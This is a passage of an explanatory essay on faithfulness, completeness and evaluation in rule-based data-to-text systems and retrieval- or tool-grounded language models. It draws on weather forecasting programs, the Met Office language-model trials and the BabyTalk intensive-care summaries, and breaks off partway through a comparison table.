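# Faithfulness in rule-based data-to-text generation and in language models grounded in retrieved documents and tools

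## Rule-based text generation and the meaning of faithfulness

Natural language generation is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with programs that write in English or other human languages. Data-to-text systems are programs of this kind that describe structured data, such as instrument readings, tables or database records, in prose. In a rule-based system, programmers write rules or templates that determine which facts the program includes and how it words them. Weather services were early customers. The company CoGenTex put its forecast writer, FoG, into operation in 1992. In 2019 the BBC used software from another company, Arria, to produce election reports for individual constituencies by the next morning, and journalists checked them before release. Most research has since moved to neural networks, and language models now write far more fluently than the older programs did.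 They also make statements that their data does not support, which makes the older systems relevant again.

### From speed readings to a sentence

*Building applied natural language generation systems* (Reiter and Dale, 1997) divides text generation into six tasks: deciding the content, planning the discourse, grouping facts into sentences, choosing words, choosing how to refer to things, and producing grammatical sentences. Raw sensor readings need processing before these tasks can start, so *An Architecture for Data-to-Text Systems* (Reiter, 2007) adds two earlier stages, signal analysis and data interpretation.

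Reiter's textbook *Natural Language Generation* (2024) describes a simplified program, DrivingFeedback, which receives a car's speed once a second, along with the street and its speed limit. In his example, the limit is 30 mph on both streets. The readings on King Street, starting at nine o'clock, are 30, 32, 35, 30, 33, 32, 27, 25, 30, 33, 33, 30, 25, 20 and 15. The car then turns into St Machar Drive, where the readings are 15, 25, 30, 32, 32 and 30.

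Signal analysis looks for patterns, which here are stretches above the speed limit. The program finds two on King Street, one from 9:00:01 to 9:00:05 with a peak of 35 and one at 9:00:09 with a peak of 33. It finds another on St Machar Drive with a peak of 32. Strictly, King Street has three, because the speed dips to exactly 30 in the middle of the first stretch and splits it in two, but the program treats the dip as noise because GPS positions are imprecise.

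Data interpretation turns patterns into information a driver would care about. The program merges the two King Street stretches into a cluster with two incidents and gives it more weight than the brief lapse on St Machar Drive. According to Reiter, developers often spend more time on this stage than on any other.

The next step is document planning, which selects the facts to include (content selection) and orders them. The rule in the example keeps every item whose importance exceeds a threshold, or the single most important item if none does, and sorts the kept items by time. It keeps the King Street cluster and leaves out St Machar Drive, whose importance does not exceed the threshold. Anyone can look up that threshold in the code to see why St Machar Drive was omitted.

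Microplanning then chooses the words: the subject *you*, the verb *speed* in the past tense, *twice* rather than *on two occasions*, and *on King Street*. Realisation handles the grammar, including the irregular past tense, the capital letter and the full stop, and produces "You sped twice on King Street."

A template with two blanks, one for the count and one for the street, would produce the same sentence. In *Building Natural Language Generation Systems*, Reiter thought templates might be simpler and cheaper for programs that write only a few kinds of sentence. In fuller systems, the order of the stages matters. *Has a Consensus NL Generation Architecture Appeared, and is it Psycholinguistically Plausible?* found that the systems it compared all ran their modules in sequence, with no feedback from later modules to earlier ones. The wording stage in such a system can phrase facts badly,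 but it has only the facts that content selection passed on.

### Testing, auditing and cost

Reiter claims that developers have complete control over rule-based systems and can test and audit them. He co-founded a company that sold such systems, so the claim deserves a closer look, and a template in the preprint of his own book provides a good test. The template reports sports results and picks the verb by the margin: *destroyed* for twenty points or more, *defeated* for five or more, and *edged* for less. The condition for *edged* is that team A's score is greater than *or equal to* team B's, so the program would print that A edged B after a 100–100 draw, and the later line for ties never runs.

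That sentence is false, and the program would produce it for every draw. But a reader of the code can find the mistake, and a single test case with equal scores exposes it. The obvious repair is to delete "or equal to". The test then fails again, now with B as the winner, because a later condition compares B's score with itself. This is why software teams keep a library of inputs with their expected outputs and rerun all of them after each change. Rules do not guarantee correct text, but they make errors repeatable and possible to locate in the code.

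Lango and Dušek (2025), in *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch*, measured how quickly engineers could trace a word in a rule-based program's output to the line of code that produced it. They had language models write programs that turn database facts into sentences, averaging 168 lines of code. Two software engineers studied one of the programs, then had to name the line that produced a highlighted word in each of 25 outputs. They succeeded every time, in 9.6 seconds on average. When given outputs with missing facts, they repaired the code in all cases, almost always within five minutes. Two engineers and one short program are a small sample, and the same tasks would surely take longer in a hospital system with thousands of rules.

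Testing is also harder when a program varies its wording to avoid monotony. Reiter has seen rule-based systems with more than a million ways to express the information in one paragraph. Testers can't list every acceptable output in advance, so he suggests running each test input at least a hundred times and approving the distinct outputs by hand.

This much control takes a lot of labour. BabyTalk, a family of programs that summarise the records of newborns in intensive care, took about six person-years as a research project. Reiter estimates that a commercial version would have needed around fifty, and then perhaps ten people to maintain it; nobody built one. Language models have greatly reduced the work of writing small rule sets. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Building Interpretable Rule-Based Data-to-Text Systems* (2025), a model writes a rule for one training example, the software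 runs it, and the model corrects the rule if the output is wrong. Lango and Dušek's method doesn't even need human-written example texts. However, these programs start from clean facts, so they skip the signal analysis and most of the interpretation that take up developers' time. Some of Lango and Dušek's programs also crashed on new data that used a different date format.

### Retrieved documents and tools

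Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) adds a search step before a language model writes its answer. In the usual set-up, described in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), software first cuts a document collection into short passages and indexes them both by their exact words and by a numerical representation of their meaning. When a question arrives, the system turns it into one or more search queries, fetches the best-matching passages, and gives them to the model with the question. The model then writes the answer, usually with citations. A typical instruction, from the baseline system in *Disco-RAG* (2026), tells the model to use the retrieved passages "as the only source of factual claims", but nothing in the software enforces this. In *RAG as a collapsed NLG pipeline*, Sivaprasad, Sundararajan and Howcroft (2026) argue that RAG collapses the classical pipeline and only partly rebuilds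 it.

A tool-backed model gets its material by calling programs, such as a database query, a calculator or code it has just written. The model writes a request in a fixed format, ordinary software executes it, and the result is added to the model's input as text. The model then writes its answer from that text or makes another call. A tool-backed version of DrivingFeedback might send a query that counts speeding incidents by street, receive "King Street, 2; St Machar Drive, 1", and write the driver a sentence. The counting is then as reliable as the query. In the simplest version of this design, however, the model still composes the sentence word by word, including the numbers, so the report may not say *twice* even when the query correctly returns 2.

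### Faithful, true, complete, useful

A text is faithful when its source supports every statement in it. The source is whatever the text is supposed to be based on, such as a table of speeds, retrieved passages or the rows returned by a query. A faithful text can still be false, because the source may be wrong. If the council had raised the limit on King Street to 40 but the map data still had it at 30, "You sped twice on King Street" would be faithful to the data but false.

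A statement can also be true without being supported by the source. Reiter gave an early version of ChatGPT a table of wind, rain and temperature figures without units and asked for a forecast. The model wrote the wind speeds in km/h and the temperatures in °C. Both units were unsupported, meaning that the source contradicted or did not contain them. The temperatures happened to be in Celsius, but the wind speeds were in miles per hour. That error could do harm, because some maintenance work on oil rigs is safe only in winds below 10 mph. The forecast gave a maximum of 12 km/h, which is less than 8 mph, when the actual maximum was 12 mph. Models have improved a great deal since then.

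Researchers often call unsupported statements hallucinations, and *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) separates intrinsic ones, which contradict the input, from extrinsic ones, which add to it. Applying either label still requires judgement about what counts as support. The raw speed table has three stretches above the limit on King Street, so a checker using only those numbers would mark *twice* as an error, while one who accepts the noise rule would pass it.

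Completeness depends on the task, and "omission" covers two different failures. In some tasks the text has to state every fact in the input. If a program must mention a restaurant's name, price range and cuisine, leaving out the price range is an omission, and anyone can find it by checking the text against the input. Most data-to-text systems, however, summarise their input, which may be millions of numbers from a weather model. In a summary, an omission is a missing fact that the reader needed, so identifying one requires knowing who the reader is. DrivingFeedback omitted the lapse on St Machar Drive by the first standard, but probably not by the second, unless the reader was someone like a driving instructor who wanted every incident. Reiter considered ChatGPT's forecast adequate for the general public. It was inadequate for an oil rig, even apart from the units, because it gave no times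 at which the wind would be above or below 10.

Usefulness is harder still to establish from the text alone. In the late 1990s Reiter and his colleagues built STOP, a program that wrote personal leaflets for smokers from their answers to a questionnaire, and tested it on 2,553 people. Six months later, 3.5% of those sent a personal leaflet had stopped smoking, compared with 4.4% of those sent a standard leaflet and 2.6% of those sent only a thank-you letter. The difference between the two leaflet groups was well within what chance could produce, so the trial does not show that tailoring did harm, but it gave no sign that tailoring helped. Checking the leaflets against the questionnaires could not have revealed this.

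### Two measures

Faithfulness and completeness, unlike usefulness, lend themselves to counting. Let T be the set of statements in the text, D the set of statements that the source supports, and R those statements in D that the reader needs. Then

precision = |T ∩ D| / |T|

recall = |T ∩ R| / |R|

Precision is the share of the text's claims that the source supports. Recall is the share of the information the reader needs that the text contains.

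Reiter's weather table can serve again. At three-hour intervals from midnight the wind is 10, 11, 12, 9, 10, 12, 9 and 9, there is no rain, and the temperature starts at 6 and peaks at 15. Suppose a rig supervisor, who may schedule certain work only when the wind is below 10, needs four facts from it, and a short forecast makes five statements:

| Statement | In the text | Source supports it | Supervisor needs it |
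|---|---|---|---|
| The wind peaks at 12 | yes | yes | yes |
| There is no rain | yes | yes | yes |
| The temperature starts at 6 | yes | yes | no |
| The temperature peaks at 15 | yes | yes | no |
| Gusts will be stronger | yes | no | no |
| The wind is below 10 at 09:00 | no | yes | yes |
| The wind is below 10 at 18:00 and 21:00 | no | yes | yes |

The source supports four of the five statements, so precision is 80%. Two of the four needed facts are there, so recall is 50%.

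Deleting the gusts raises precision to 100% but leaves the supervisor no better informed about when to work. A worse text would be "The wind will be 9 at 09:00, and 9 again at 18:00 and 21:00." The table supports every word, so precision is 100%, and recall is still 50%. But a supervisor would naturally infer that the whole working day is safe, when the wind at 15:00 is 12. A text with full recall can also mislead. Reiter imagines a match in which Miovski scores twice for Aberdeen and Middleton once for Dundee. A report that Miovski scored two goals for Aberdeen and Middleton scored one includes both tallies correctly, but it leads the reader to think that Middleton plays for Aberdeen. The formulas for precision and recall count only statements, so they miss false implications like these.

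The measures also weight every statement equally, although falsely reporting that a patient is vomiting matters more than falsely reporting that his wife is. And because R lies inside D, they don't count a fact as omitted if the reader needs it but the source lacks it. With RAG, the scores therefore depend on what counts as the source. If D covers only the passages that the search step returned, an answer can reach 100% on both measures even though the search missed the one document that mattered. In *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026) describe an open competition with 105 questions. They check each sentence of an answer against the document it cites, and separately count how many key facts the answer contains, using facts drawn from documents judged relevant to the question.

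Builders of rule-based systems decided what to say before how to word it, asked users what a text had to include, and could trace a word back to the line of code that produced it. A language model given retrieved passages or a query result does much of that work at once, inside a network that nobody can read line by line. Which of the earlier practices still improve precision and recall when a model writes the text, and where do they stop working?

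## Marine weather forecasts written by rules and by language models

Programs have written marine forecasts since the 1980s. Kittredge (1986) described RAREAS, a Canadian program that turned predicted weather into forecasts for mariners. One of its designers later worked on FoG, which Environment Canada used from 1992. Marcoux, Mclean and colleagues report in *SCRIBE marine* that another Canadian system, Scribe, had been writing public forecasts for several years when its developers extended it to all of the weather service's marine forecasts in about 2003. Weather services evidently found these programs good enough to keep, but the best evidence of how often forecasters had to correct one comes from SumTime-Mousam, which researchers at the University of Aberdeen built with the forecasting company Weathernews.

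SumTime-Mousam drafted 150 forecasts a day for offshore oil rigs. It worked from the output of a numerical weather model, which simulates the atmosphere to predict wind, waves and other quantities at fixed intervals. A forecaster first checked these figures against satellite maps and their own experience, corrected them where necessary and ran SumTime-Mousam. On reading the draft, the forecaster often noticed something else in the figures, and might correct them and run the program again. Once satisfied with the data, the forecaster edited the text and sent it to the customer.

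### Selecting readings with straight lines

A wind statement in one of these forecasts covers a whole day in about ten words, so it has to leave out most of the readings. In *Exploiting a parallel TEXT*, Sripada, Reiter and colleagues collected 1,045 forecasts together with the numbers that forecasters looked at while writing them. They found that forecasters tended to pick readings that marked the trends.

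They therefore borrowed a method from data mining, bottom-up segmentation, which approximates a series of readings with straight lines. It starts by joining each reading to the next with a line. It then repeatedly merges the two neighbouring lines that a single line can replace with the least error, until any further merge would push the error over a set limit. SumTime-Mousam reported the readings at the ends of the remaining lines. Weathernews could change the limit in a control file, and a higher limit meant fewer lines and a shorter text.

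In the data for 14 July 2003 the wind blew from the east-southeast (ESE) all day, and only its speed changed:

| Hour | 00 | 03 | 06 | 09 | 12 | 15 | 18 | 21 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind speed (knots) | 12 | 12 | 11 | 11 | 10 | 8 | 9 | 11 | 13 |
| One straight line | 12.0 | 12.1 | 12.3 | 12.4 | 12.5 | 12.6 | 12.8 | 12.9 | 13.0 |
| Two lines meeting at 15:00 | 12.0 | 11.2 | 10.4 | 9.6 | 8.8 | 8.0 | 9.7 | 11.3 | 13.0 |

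The last three readings, 9, 11 and 13, lie exactly on a line, so joining them adds no error. Joining the other short lines adds little error and leaves two lines, one falling from 12 knots at the start of the day to 8 at 15:00 and the other rising to 13 at midnight. Replacing those two with a single line would show a slow rise from 12 knots to 13 over the day. At 15:00 that line is at 12.6 knots, but the reading is 8. If error is measured as the sum of the squared gaps between the lines and the readings, the two lines have an error of about 5 and the single line has an error of about 49, so any limit between those values keeps the turn at 15:00.

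That left three readings to describe. The draft began "ESE 10-15 gradually easing 10 or less by mid afternoon" and continued "then increasing 11-16 by midnight". The program gave speeds as ranges, so 12 knots became 10-15 and 13 became 11-16. The forecaster replaced the whole statement with "ESE 10-15 decreasing 10 or less for a time later".

The forecaster had noticed that the wind stayed between 10 and 15 knots all day except at 15:00 and 18:00, and treated the lull as a brief exception to a steady wind. The edited version is simpler, and it doesn't suggest that the wind ends the day noticeably stronger than it began, when the difference is one knot. But the edit removed the time of the lull. A supervisor with a job that needs wind below 10 knots would learn from the draft that the wind should have dropped by mid-afternoon, but from the edited version only that it will drop at some point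 later. Neither text gives the time when the wind rises above 10 knots again.

The builders had also tried a rule from an expert. One forecaster, thinking aloud as he worked, described a different method: report the first reading, then the next one that differs from it by some significant amount, such as five knots. Suppose a southerly wind rises by one knot every three hours, from 5 knots at the start of the day to 13 at the end. Segmentation fits one line and reports both ends. The forecaster's rule reports 5 and then 10, at 15:00. No later reading differs from 10 by five knots, so the text gives mid-afternoon as the end of the rise, although the wind keeps rising until midnight. Segmentation did better when the team compared the two methods, and the forecaster eventually agreed. He selected readings well but had not described accurately how he did it. Reiter, Sripada and Robertson (2003)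 found that the poor quality of knowledge from experts and from collections of texts was the main problem in building the rules for both SumTime-Mousam and the STOP smoking leaflets.

In a test against the collected forecasts, an early version of the program selected content that matched the forecasters' in about 85% of cases. Most of the mismatches came from days with complicated weather. Sripada and colleagues believe that on those days forecasters worked from an overview of the weather, which the program lacked because it looked for trends in one column of numbers.

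### Grice's maxims

Data miners want segmentation to compress a series with as little loss as possible, but a forecast reader's needs are slightly different. In *Segmenting Time Series for Weather Forecasting*, the Aberdeen team examined how to adapt the method for text. They later observed that all of their changes could count as applications of the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims. Under these maxims, a cooperative speaker says only what they have grounds to believe (Quality), gives as much information as the hearer needs and no more (Quantity), keeps to the point (Relevance), and is clear and brief (Manner).

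The wind example fits this description fairly well. Both lines start and end at real readings, so every speed in the draft comes from the data, and the error limit keeps out small fluctuations. The maxims also explain why a correct forecast that gives only the morning and evening winds can mislead a rig supervisor. Readers who expect a forecaster to cooperate will assume that nothing important happens in the afternoon if the forecast doesn't mention it.

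It is less clear that the maxims help anyone write a program. Robert Dale, Reiter's co-author on the six tasks of text generation, had argued earlier in *The Role of the Gricean Maxims in the Generation of Referring Expressions* that it is misleading to treat them as directives. He said the desired behaviour follows naturally if generation is a matter of achieving a goal. He was writing about phrases that pick out an object, not about forecasts, but SumTime-Mousam supports his view to some extent. A programmer can't work out where to set the error limit from "Give as much information as the reader needs". Knowing that the reader is deciding when to unload a boat helps much more. A Weathernews forecaster similarly told the team that he and his colleagues had learned over the years what oil company staff needed to know, and that they wrote each statement to get a particular message across.

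### What forecasters changed in the drafts

Weathernews saved the final data and the final text of its forecasts. The Aberdeen team collected 2,728 of them from June to August 2003, about a million words in all, and ran SumTime-Mousam again on the final data to recover the drafts. Software then cut each draft and each final text into phrases, one for each point in time, and paired them up. One forecast came out like this:

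| Draft | Text sent to the customer |
|---|---|
| SW 20-25 | SW 22-27 |
| backing SSW 28-33 by midday | (no matching phrase) |
| then gradually increasing 34-39 by midnight | gradually increasing SSW 34-39 |

("Backing" means that the wind direction shifts anticlockwise.)

Of 73,041 phrases, 60% were identical in the draft and the final text, 30% had changed, and 10% had no partner. A phrase without a partner, like the middle one here, usually meant that the forecaster disagreed with the program's choice of readings. Here the forecaster may have thought that only the steady increase through the day mattered, and that the midday reading distracted from it.

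The team counted 54,919 edits within the paired phrases. Of these, 65% were added or deleted words, 20% were changes to speeds, directions and other data, and 15% were other word replacements. About 70% of the additions and deletions were deletions, so in the forecasters' judgment the program more often wrote too much than too little, whereas BT-Nurse, one of the BabyTalk hospital programs, under-reported. However, deleting a word is quicker than thinking of one to add, and busy editors may have let some omissions pass. Because of this difference in effort, the team concluded that the program should include a word when in doubt.

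None of these figures is an error rate, because one decision about content can lead to several edits and some edits are matters of taste. In the example above, the forecaster deleted the midday phrase and then had to move "SSW" to the last phrase and drop "then". Deleting "by midnight" was a matter of taste, since some forecasters leave out the time when a change lasts until the end of the forecast period and others include it. SumTime-Mousam always used "easing" for a falling wind, which most forecasters accepted, but three usually changed it to "decreasing".

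Individual forecasters edited between 4% and 93% of phrases. The forecaster who edited 93% was one of the most experienced people at the company and took pride in well-crafted forecasts. Differences in how many mistakes the program made are unlikely to explain such a wide range. Reiter later judged in *Human editing of NLG texts* that most of the edits did not significantly improve the forecasts, and that a few probably made them worse.

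Even when a forecaster changed a number, the program hadn't necessarily made a mistake. Forecasters sometimes decided that the weather model was wrong and corrected the text but not the data. The edited text was then probably true and the draft probably false, even though only the draft matched the data. An unchanged phrase doesn't show that the program was right either, because an editor in a hurry can miss a wrong figure. To count errors, someone has to check each statement against the data, as researchers later did with basketball reports.

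The edits are a rough measure of the work needed to correct the drafts. The team counted each added or replaced word as five units of effort and each deleted word as one. By this measure, editing the drafts took 15% of the effort of writing the forecasts from scratch. The team didn't time anyone, and the figure leaves out the effort of reading and checking the drafts.

Reiter later wondered whether the program should have estimated its own confidence and sent only doubtful forecasts to a person, but the team never tried this. He advises people planning similar systems to let the program write the straightforward content in a way that guarantees accuracy, and have the expert add the more complicated parts. Otherwise the expert has to check everything, which in his experience takes far longer than fixing the language.

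### What "by evening" means

Forecasters also used the same words for different things, which was a more serious problem than the argument over "easing", where the two words meant much the same. Weather services have standard terms for cloud cover and rain, but nobody had given the Weathernews forecasters a list of which hours each time phrase stood for, and they rarely wrote the hour itself.

Sripada and colleagues tried to recover the meanings from the data. Suppose a forecast has the wind "veering SW 10-14 by evening". If the 18:00 reading is the only one with a southwesterly wind of 10 to 14 knots, then that forecaster meant 18:00. Their software extracted 8,198 wind phrases, of which 3,654 contained a usable expression of time, and matched 2,539 of those to a reading. The meanings turned out to be much vaguer and more varied than the team had expected. They asked experts for their preferred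 phrases, which were different again, and then settled on a list for the program:

| Time | Most common phrase in the forecasts | Experts' suggestion | SumTime-Mousam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | by midday | during midday | by morning |
| 12:00 | by midday | around midday | by midday |
| 18:00 | by evening | in early evening | by early evening |
| 21:00 | by evening | during night | by evening |
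| 00:00 | by late evening | around midnight | by midnight |

A program that copied the most common phrase would have written "by evening" for both 18:00 and 21:00. Readers also interpret time phrases differently. In Arria's *Choosing Words to Clearly Describe Data*, Reiter recalls that almost everyone understood "by midnight" as 00:00, but that other time phrases were more ambiguous. The article gives the example of someone who misunderstands such a phrase and plans to unload a supply boat at 21:00, when conditions are unsuitable.

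Forecasters varied in the same way in their choice of verbs. A machine-learning program could find rules that predicted when a particular forecaster would write "easing" and when "decreasing", but none that worked for the forecasters as a group. Reiter and Sripada concluded in *Human Variation and Lexical Choice* (2002) that people probably attach slightly different meanings to the same words, whereas much research on language processing assumes that a community shares fixed meanings. If people do differ in this way, a collection of human texts is a poor model for a program to imitate, at least when the exact meaning of a word matters.

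*Choosing Words in Computer-Generated Weather Forecasts* (Reiter, Sripada and colleagues, 2005) describes the policy the team adopted instead. The program always used the same word for the same data, and avoided words that only a few forecasters used or that different forecasters interpreted differently. The team then tested how well oil rig staff and other regular readers of marine forecasts understood human and computer texts about the same weather, and asked which they preferred. Some of the texts were hybrids, for which a forecaster selected the content and the program chose the words. In early results, readers made fewer mistakes on comprehension questions with the hybrids.

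Readers also tended to prefer SumTime-Mousam's texts to those of human forecasters, partly because of the wording. Reiter and colleagues thought this might be the first evaluation in which computer-generated texts had done better than human ones. The program's advantage was that it used words more consistently than the forecasters, who wrote many forecasts a day under time pressure. However, the editing study had found weaknesses in how the program selected content, and the success of the hybrids suggests that people were still better at that.

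### Two language models and the Shipping Forecast

Forecasters at the Met Office, Britain's national weather service, write the Shipping Forecast by hand, using words with official meanings. Galvin (2018), in *The Shipping Forecast*, describes these meanings as "particular and restricted". For example, visibility is "very poor" below 0.6 nautical miles and "poor" from 0.6 to 2. The forecast covers 31 sea areas and must fit into about 350 words, or 380 late in the evening, when it includes Trafalgar.

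In 2025 the Met Office and Amazon Web Services (AWS) tested whether language models could write marine forecasts. *The Promising Potential of Vision Language Models* (Steele, Monti and colleagues, 2025) compared two designs. In one, rules first turned the weather data for a sea area into a written description. A language model, Amazon's Nova Pro 1.0, then wrote the forecast using this description, a set of instructions and 21 examples. Where possible, the instructions reused the Met Office's guidance for its human forecasters.

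The other design used no written description and relied on a smaller model, Nova Lite 1.0, which accepts video as well as text. The team turned each quantity, such as visibility, into a one-second video of the sea area, with one frame for each hour of the day. They had about 1,500 videos with matching forecasts from December 2024 to February 2025, and used 70% to train the model and the rest to tune and test it. Training a separate model for each quantity worked better than training one for all quantities.

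Steele and colleagues scored both designs by counting the words they shared with the forecaster's text. Precision was the share of the model's words that also appeared in the forecaster's text, and recall was the share of the forecaster's words that the model produced. The F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), is low if either is low.

| | Language model: precision | Recall | F1 | Video model: precision | Recall | F1 |
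|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea state | 78% | 73% | 75% | 89% | 44% | 59% |
| Visibility | 70% | 80% | 75% | 89% | 50% | 64% |
| Weather | 40% | 44% | 42% | 51% | 38% | 44% |
| Wind | 58% | 57% | 57% | 53% | 32% | 40% |
| Average F1 | | | 62% | | | 52% |

For sea state, 89% of the video model's words matched the forecaster's, but it produced only 44% of the words the forecaster used. The language model left out less and had a better overall score.

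The language model also had better information than the video model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using text rather than video. Weather services run their models many times with slight variations, and the spread of the results shows how uncertain a prediction is. For quantities such as wind speed, the language model received a low and a high value from this spread, chosen in earlier Met Office work, while the video model received only the middle value. A forecaster's "5 to 7" may well express such a spread. This difference can't fully explain the video model's poor recall, however, because its recall was also poor for sea state, where the wave data came as a single prediction.

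Rules also helped the video model. The first videos showed continuous values on a colour scale, which the model had trouble relating to numbers. When the team sorted the values into the Shipping Forecast's own categories beforehand, the F1 score for weather type rose from 21% to 41%. This sorting is similar to DrivingFeedback's data interpretation stage.

### Agreement with a forecaster and agreement with the weather

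These figures for precision and recall do not measure faithfulness or completeness, because they compare the words of two texts and never look at the source. Suppose the forecaster wrote "Good, occasionally poor" for visibility:

| Model's text | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 100% | 33% | 50% |
| Good, occasionally moderate | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| Mainly good, poor at times | 40% | 67% | 50% |

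The text that replaces the poor visibility with something milder scores highest. The last text has nearly the same meaning as the forecaster's but scores no higher than "Good" alone, which omits the danger. Such strictness is partly justified because the Shipping Forecast has a fixed vocabulary, and a free paraphrase would break its rules. Steele and colleagues rejected a softer measure, which compares meanings, because it made the models look better than they were. But exact matching also rewards imitation. They found that training the video models past their normal stopping point raised the scores, which they attribute to the models memorising precise patterns of words.

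Forecasters can be wrong too. *Objective Verification of the UK inshore waters forecast* (Sharpe, 2017) describes the software the Met Office uses to check its forecasts. It interprets the forecasters' text and compares it with observations and with a reconstruction of the actual weather. According to the Met Office's *Smarter forecasts, safer seas*, the Shipping Forecast in 2024 was correct 82% of the time for wind speed, 88% for wind direction and 75% for sea state. A model that copied the forecasters perfectly would therefore score 100% for matching their words but still get the sea state wrong a quarter of the time, and it would score lower if it disagreed with them and was right. There is also no score for how well one forecaster's text matches another's, so nobody knows how close to 100% a competent human would come. Given the Weathernews study, the figure is probably not very high,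 even with a stricter vocabulary.

AWS's *The Met Office Makes Leaps in Last Mile Forecast Generation* reports 83% accuracy for gale warnings, again by comparison with the forecasters. A separate score makes sense because a gale warning matters more than most other words in the forecast. But a single percentage doesn't separate missed gales from false alarms, which have very different consequences for a small boat.

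The scores are also a poor guide to what language models can do now, because much stronger models have since replaced all those tested. Both Nova models belong to Amazon's first generation. Nova Pro's F1 score was 5% higher than that of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the team tried in its place. A current model would presumably do better, but exact matching would still not measure whether its forecasts were true. The Met Office described the trial as non-operational and had no plans to have AI write the Shipping Forecast.

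It has a separate prototype that does write complete first drafts, in real time. Forecasters currently adapt the previous forecast, which is six hours old. The prototype would instead give them a draft based on the latest data. In trials, its text was as accurate as the forecasters' own. Accuracy here presumably means agreement with the weather, as in the Met Office's other checks, so this result isn't comparable with the language models' 62% and 52%.

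It is less clear how the prototype produces its sentences. The Met Office says in its announcement that the system generates text "directly from model data", using probabilities from many runs of the weather model, and mentions "potential for further AI enhancement". Practical Boat Owner called the system "AI-assisted", a label the Met Office did not use. Michael Sharpe, who speaks for the project in the announcement, had worked on a related task for some years. *Using probabilistic model data to generate area marine forecasts* (Sharpe, Dodds and colleagues, 2021) describes generating the wind part of another forecast, for coastal waters, from the same kind of data. All this would fit a rule-based system to which the Met Office might later add a language model. But the word "further" could equally mean that the prototype already uses some AI, and the announcement doesn't make clear whether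 it does.

### Rules for three hundred products

Rules can draft the Shipping Forecast, and Steele and colleagues accept that rules work where programmers can spell out how to convert the data into text. But the researchers argue that writing rules for each of the Met Office's nearly 300 text products would create an "unnecessary proliferation of isolated microservices", meaning small separate programs that all need maintenance. They expect demand for forecasts tailored to particular users to make this worse. A language model can use instructions already written for human staff, and a new product might need only new instructions and examples. This could save considerable time, since AWS estimates that forecasters spend about 2,920 hours a year, or eight hours a day, on some of the key marine warnings alone.

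Lareau, Dras and Dale, who were developing a program to describe Australian football matches in English and the Aboriginal language Arrernte, had already observed that hand-written rules for selecting content take a lot of work to adapt to a new subject. For example, Weathernews's error limits suited wind over the North Sea, but there is no reason to expect them to help identify the important moments of a football match.

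However, the 300 products are all about weather, and many of them must share data and vocabulary. Scribe's developers adapted their public forecast framework with a new set of rules and covered all of the Canadian service's marine forecasts within about a year. Language models can now also write small rule sets, which reduces the work further. The Met Office's trial also relied on more separate parts than the argument implies. The better of its two designs depended on rules to describe the data, and the video design worked best with a separate model for each quantity, so it too would leave the Met Office with many components to maintain.

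Another reason Steele and colleagues prefer video in the long run is that a written description of the data is an information bottleneck. If the rules leave a squall out of the description, the language model can't put it in the forecast. The researchers expect a video model to do better eventually because it receives the full data. But it would also have to determine what is significant, a task SumTime-Mousam's builders worked on for years, and no one could look up an error limit to see why it had left out a change in the wind.

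*Automated Text Weather Forecasts and Large Language Models* (Gordon, 2024) describes a small program that writes public forecasts for places around the world, in various languages. Ordinary code fetches the data, rounds wind speeds to the nearest 10 km/h, works out each day's high, low and total rainfall, and estimates the snow level. GPT-4 is then instructed to write the text using only this information. Gordon did the calculations in code because GPT-4, without a tool to run code, was "terrible at simple arithmetic" when given a lot of numbers. Current models are much better at arithmetic, but adding up the rainfall in code beforehand still takes little work and is easy to test.

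Gordon's instructions also tell the model to avoid exact hours and use words such as "morning" and "evening", with "early" or "late" where needed. This is reasonable for the general public, but it leaves the model to decide when evening begins, which the Weathernews forecasters had disagreed about. Gordon could add a table matching hours to phrases, and a current model would probably follow it nearly every time. In a forecast for someone unloading a supply boat, it would be safer for code to choose the phrase and check that it appears in the finished text.

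## Summaries of intensive-care data for nurses and doctors

In neonatal intensive care, monitors record a baby's heart rate, blood pressure, temperatures and blood gases every second, and staff usually view the readings as line graphs. In an experiment, 40 doctors and nurses chose more of the right actions after reading summaries by clinical experts than after studying graphs of the same data. However, some of those summaries had taken several hours to write, so the BabyTalk researchers, in Aberdeen and Edinburgh, built programs to write such summaries. The first, BT-45, summarised about 45 minutes of data for staff who had to decide what to do next. A later one, BT-Nurse, covered a twelve-hour shift.

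The BabyTalk team tested whether people who read BT-45's summaries made good decisions. As far as the team knew, nobody had tested a data-to-text system this way before. SumTime-Mousam had been judged by the edits that Weathernews forecasters made to its drafts.

### How BT-45 chose its content

BT-45 worked in stages much like DrivingFeedback's. Signal analysis searched each sensor's readings for spikes, sudden changes and trends. The next stage combined related events. For example, if staff inserted and removed a line (a thin tube into a vein) three times in quick succession, the program recorded one failed process with three attempts. Rules also linked causes to effects and rated events for medical importance.

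The document planner then chose events mainly by their importance and their links to other events. It left out those with low ratings, including most of the brief spikes in oxygen and carbon dioxide. Apparent artefacts, which are readings caused by a sensor problem rather than the baby's condition, also got low ratings. This was usually sensible, because a probe's reading can drop to zero in seconds when it falls off, and a summary that presented this as a change in the baby would be dangerous.

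In *The Importance of Narrative and Other Lessons from an Evaluation*, Reiter, Gatt and colleagues present one baby's data with two summaries, one by BT-45 and one by clinicians. They deliberately chose a relatively poor BT-45 text, so the comparison isn't typical. The data cover 40 minutes, during which the baby had a blood transfusion and staff tried to insert a line. Two sensors measured oxygen and carbon dioxide through the skin, and another measured oxygen saturation, the percentage of the blood's haemoglobin carrying oxygen.

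| | Clinicians' summary | BT-45's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | rises steadily from 140 to 165 | stays at around 151 |
| Skin oxygen (kPa) | 7.8–9.2 at first, later spikes up to 19.2 | 9.5 at first, falls to 8.1, falls to 9.3, spikes to 14.8 |
| Skin carbon dioxide (kPa) | 5.9–7.3 at first, later spikes, with one reading of 0.4 | 6.7 at first, nothing further |
| Oxygen saturation | falls to 72% and later 65%, with several episodes of artefact | falls to 65%, no mention of artefacts |
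| Core temperature (°C) | falls to 36.2, jumps to 40, drops to 28.5 | falls to 36.2, spikes to 40.5 |
| Line into a vein | several attempts | three failed attempts |

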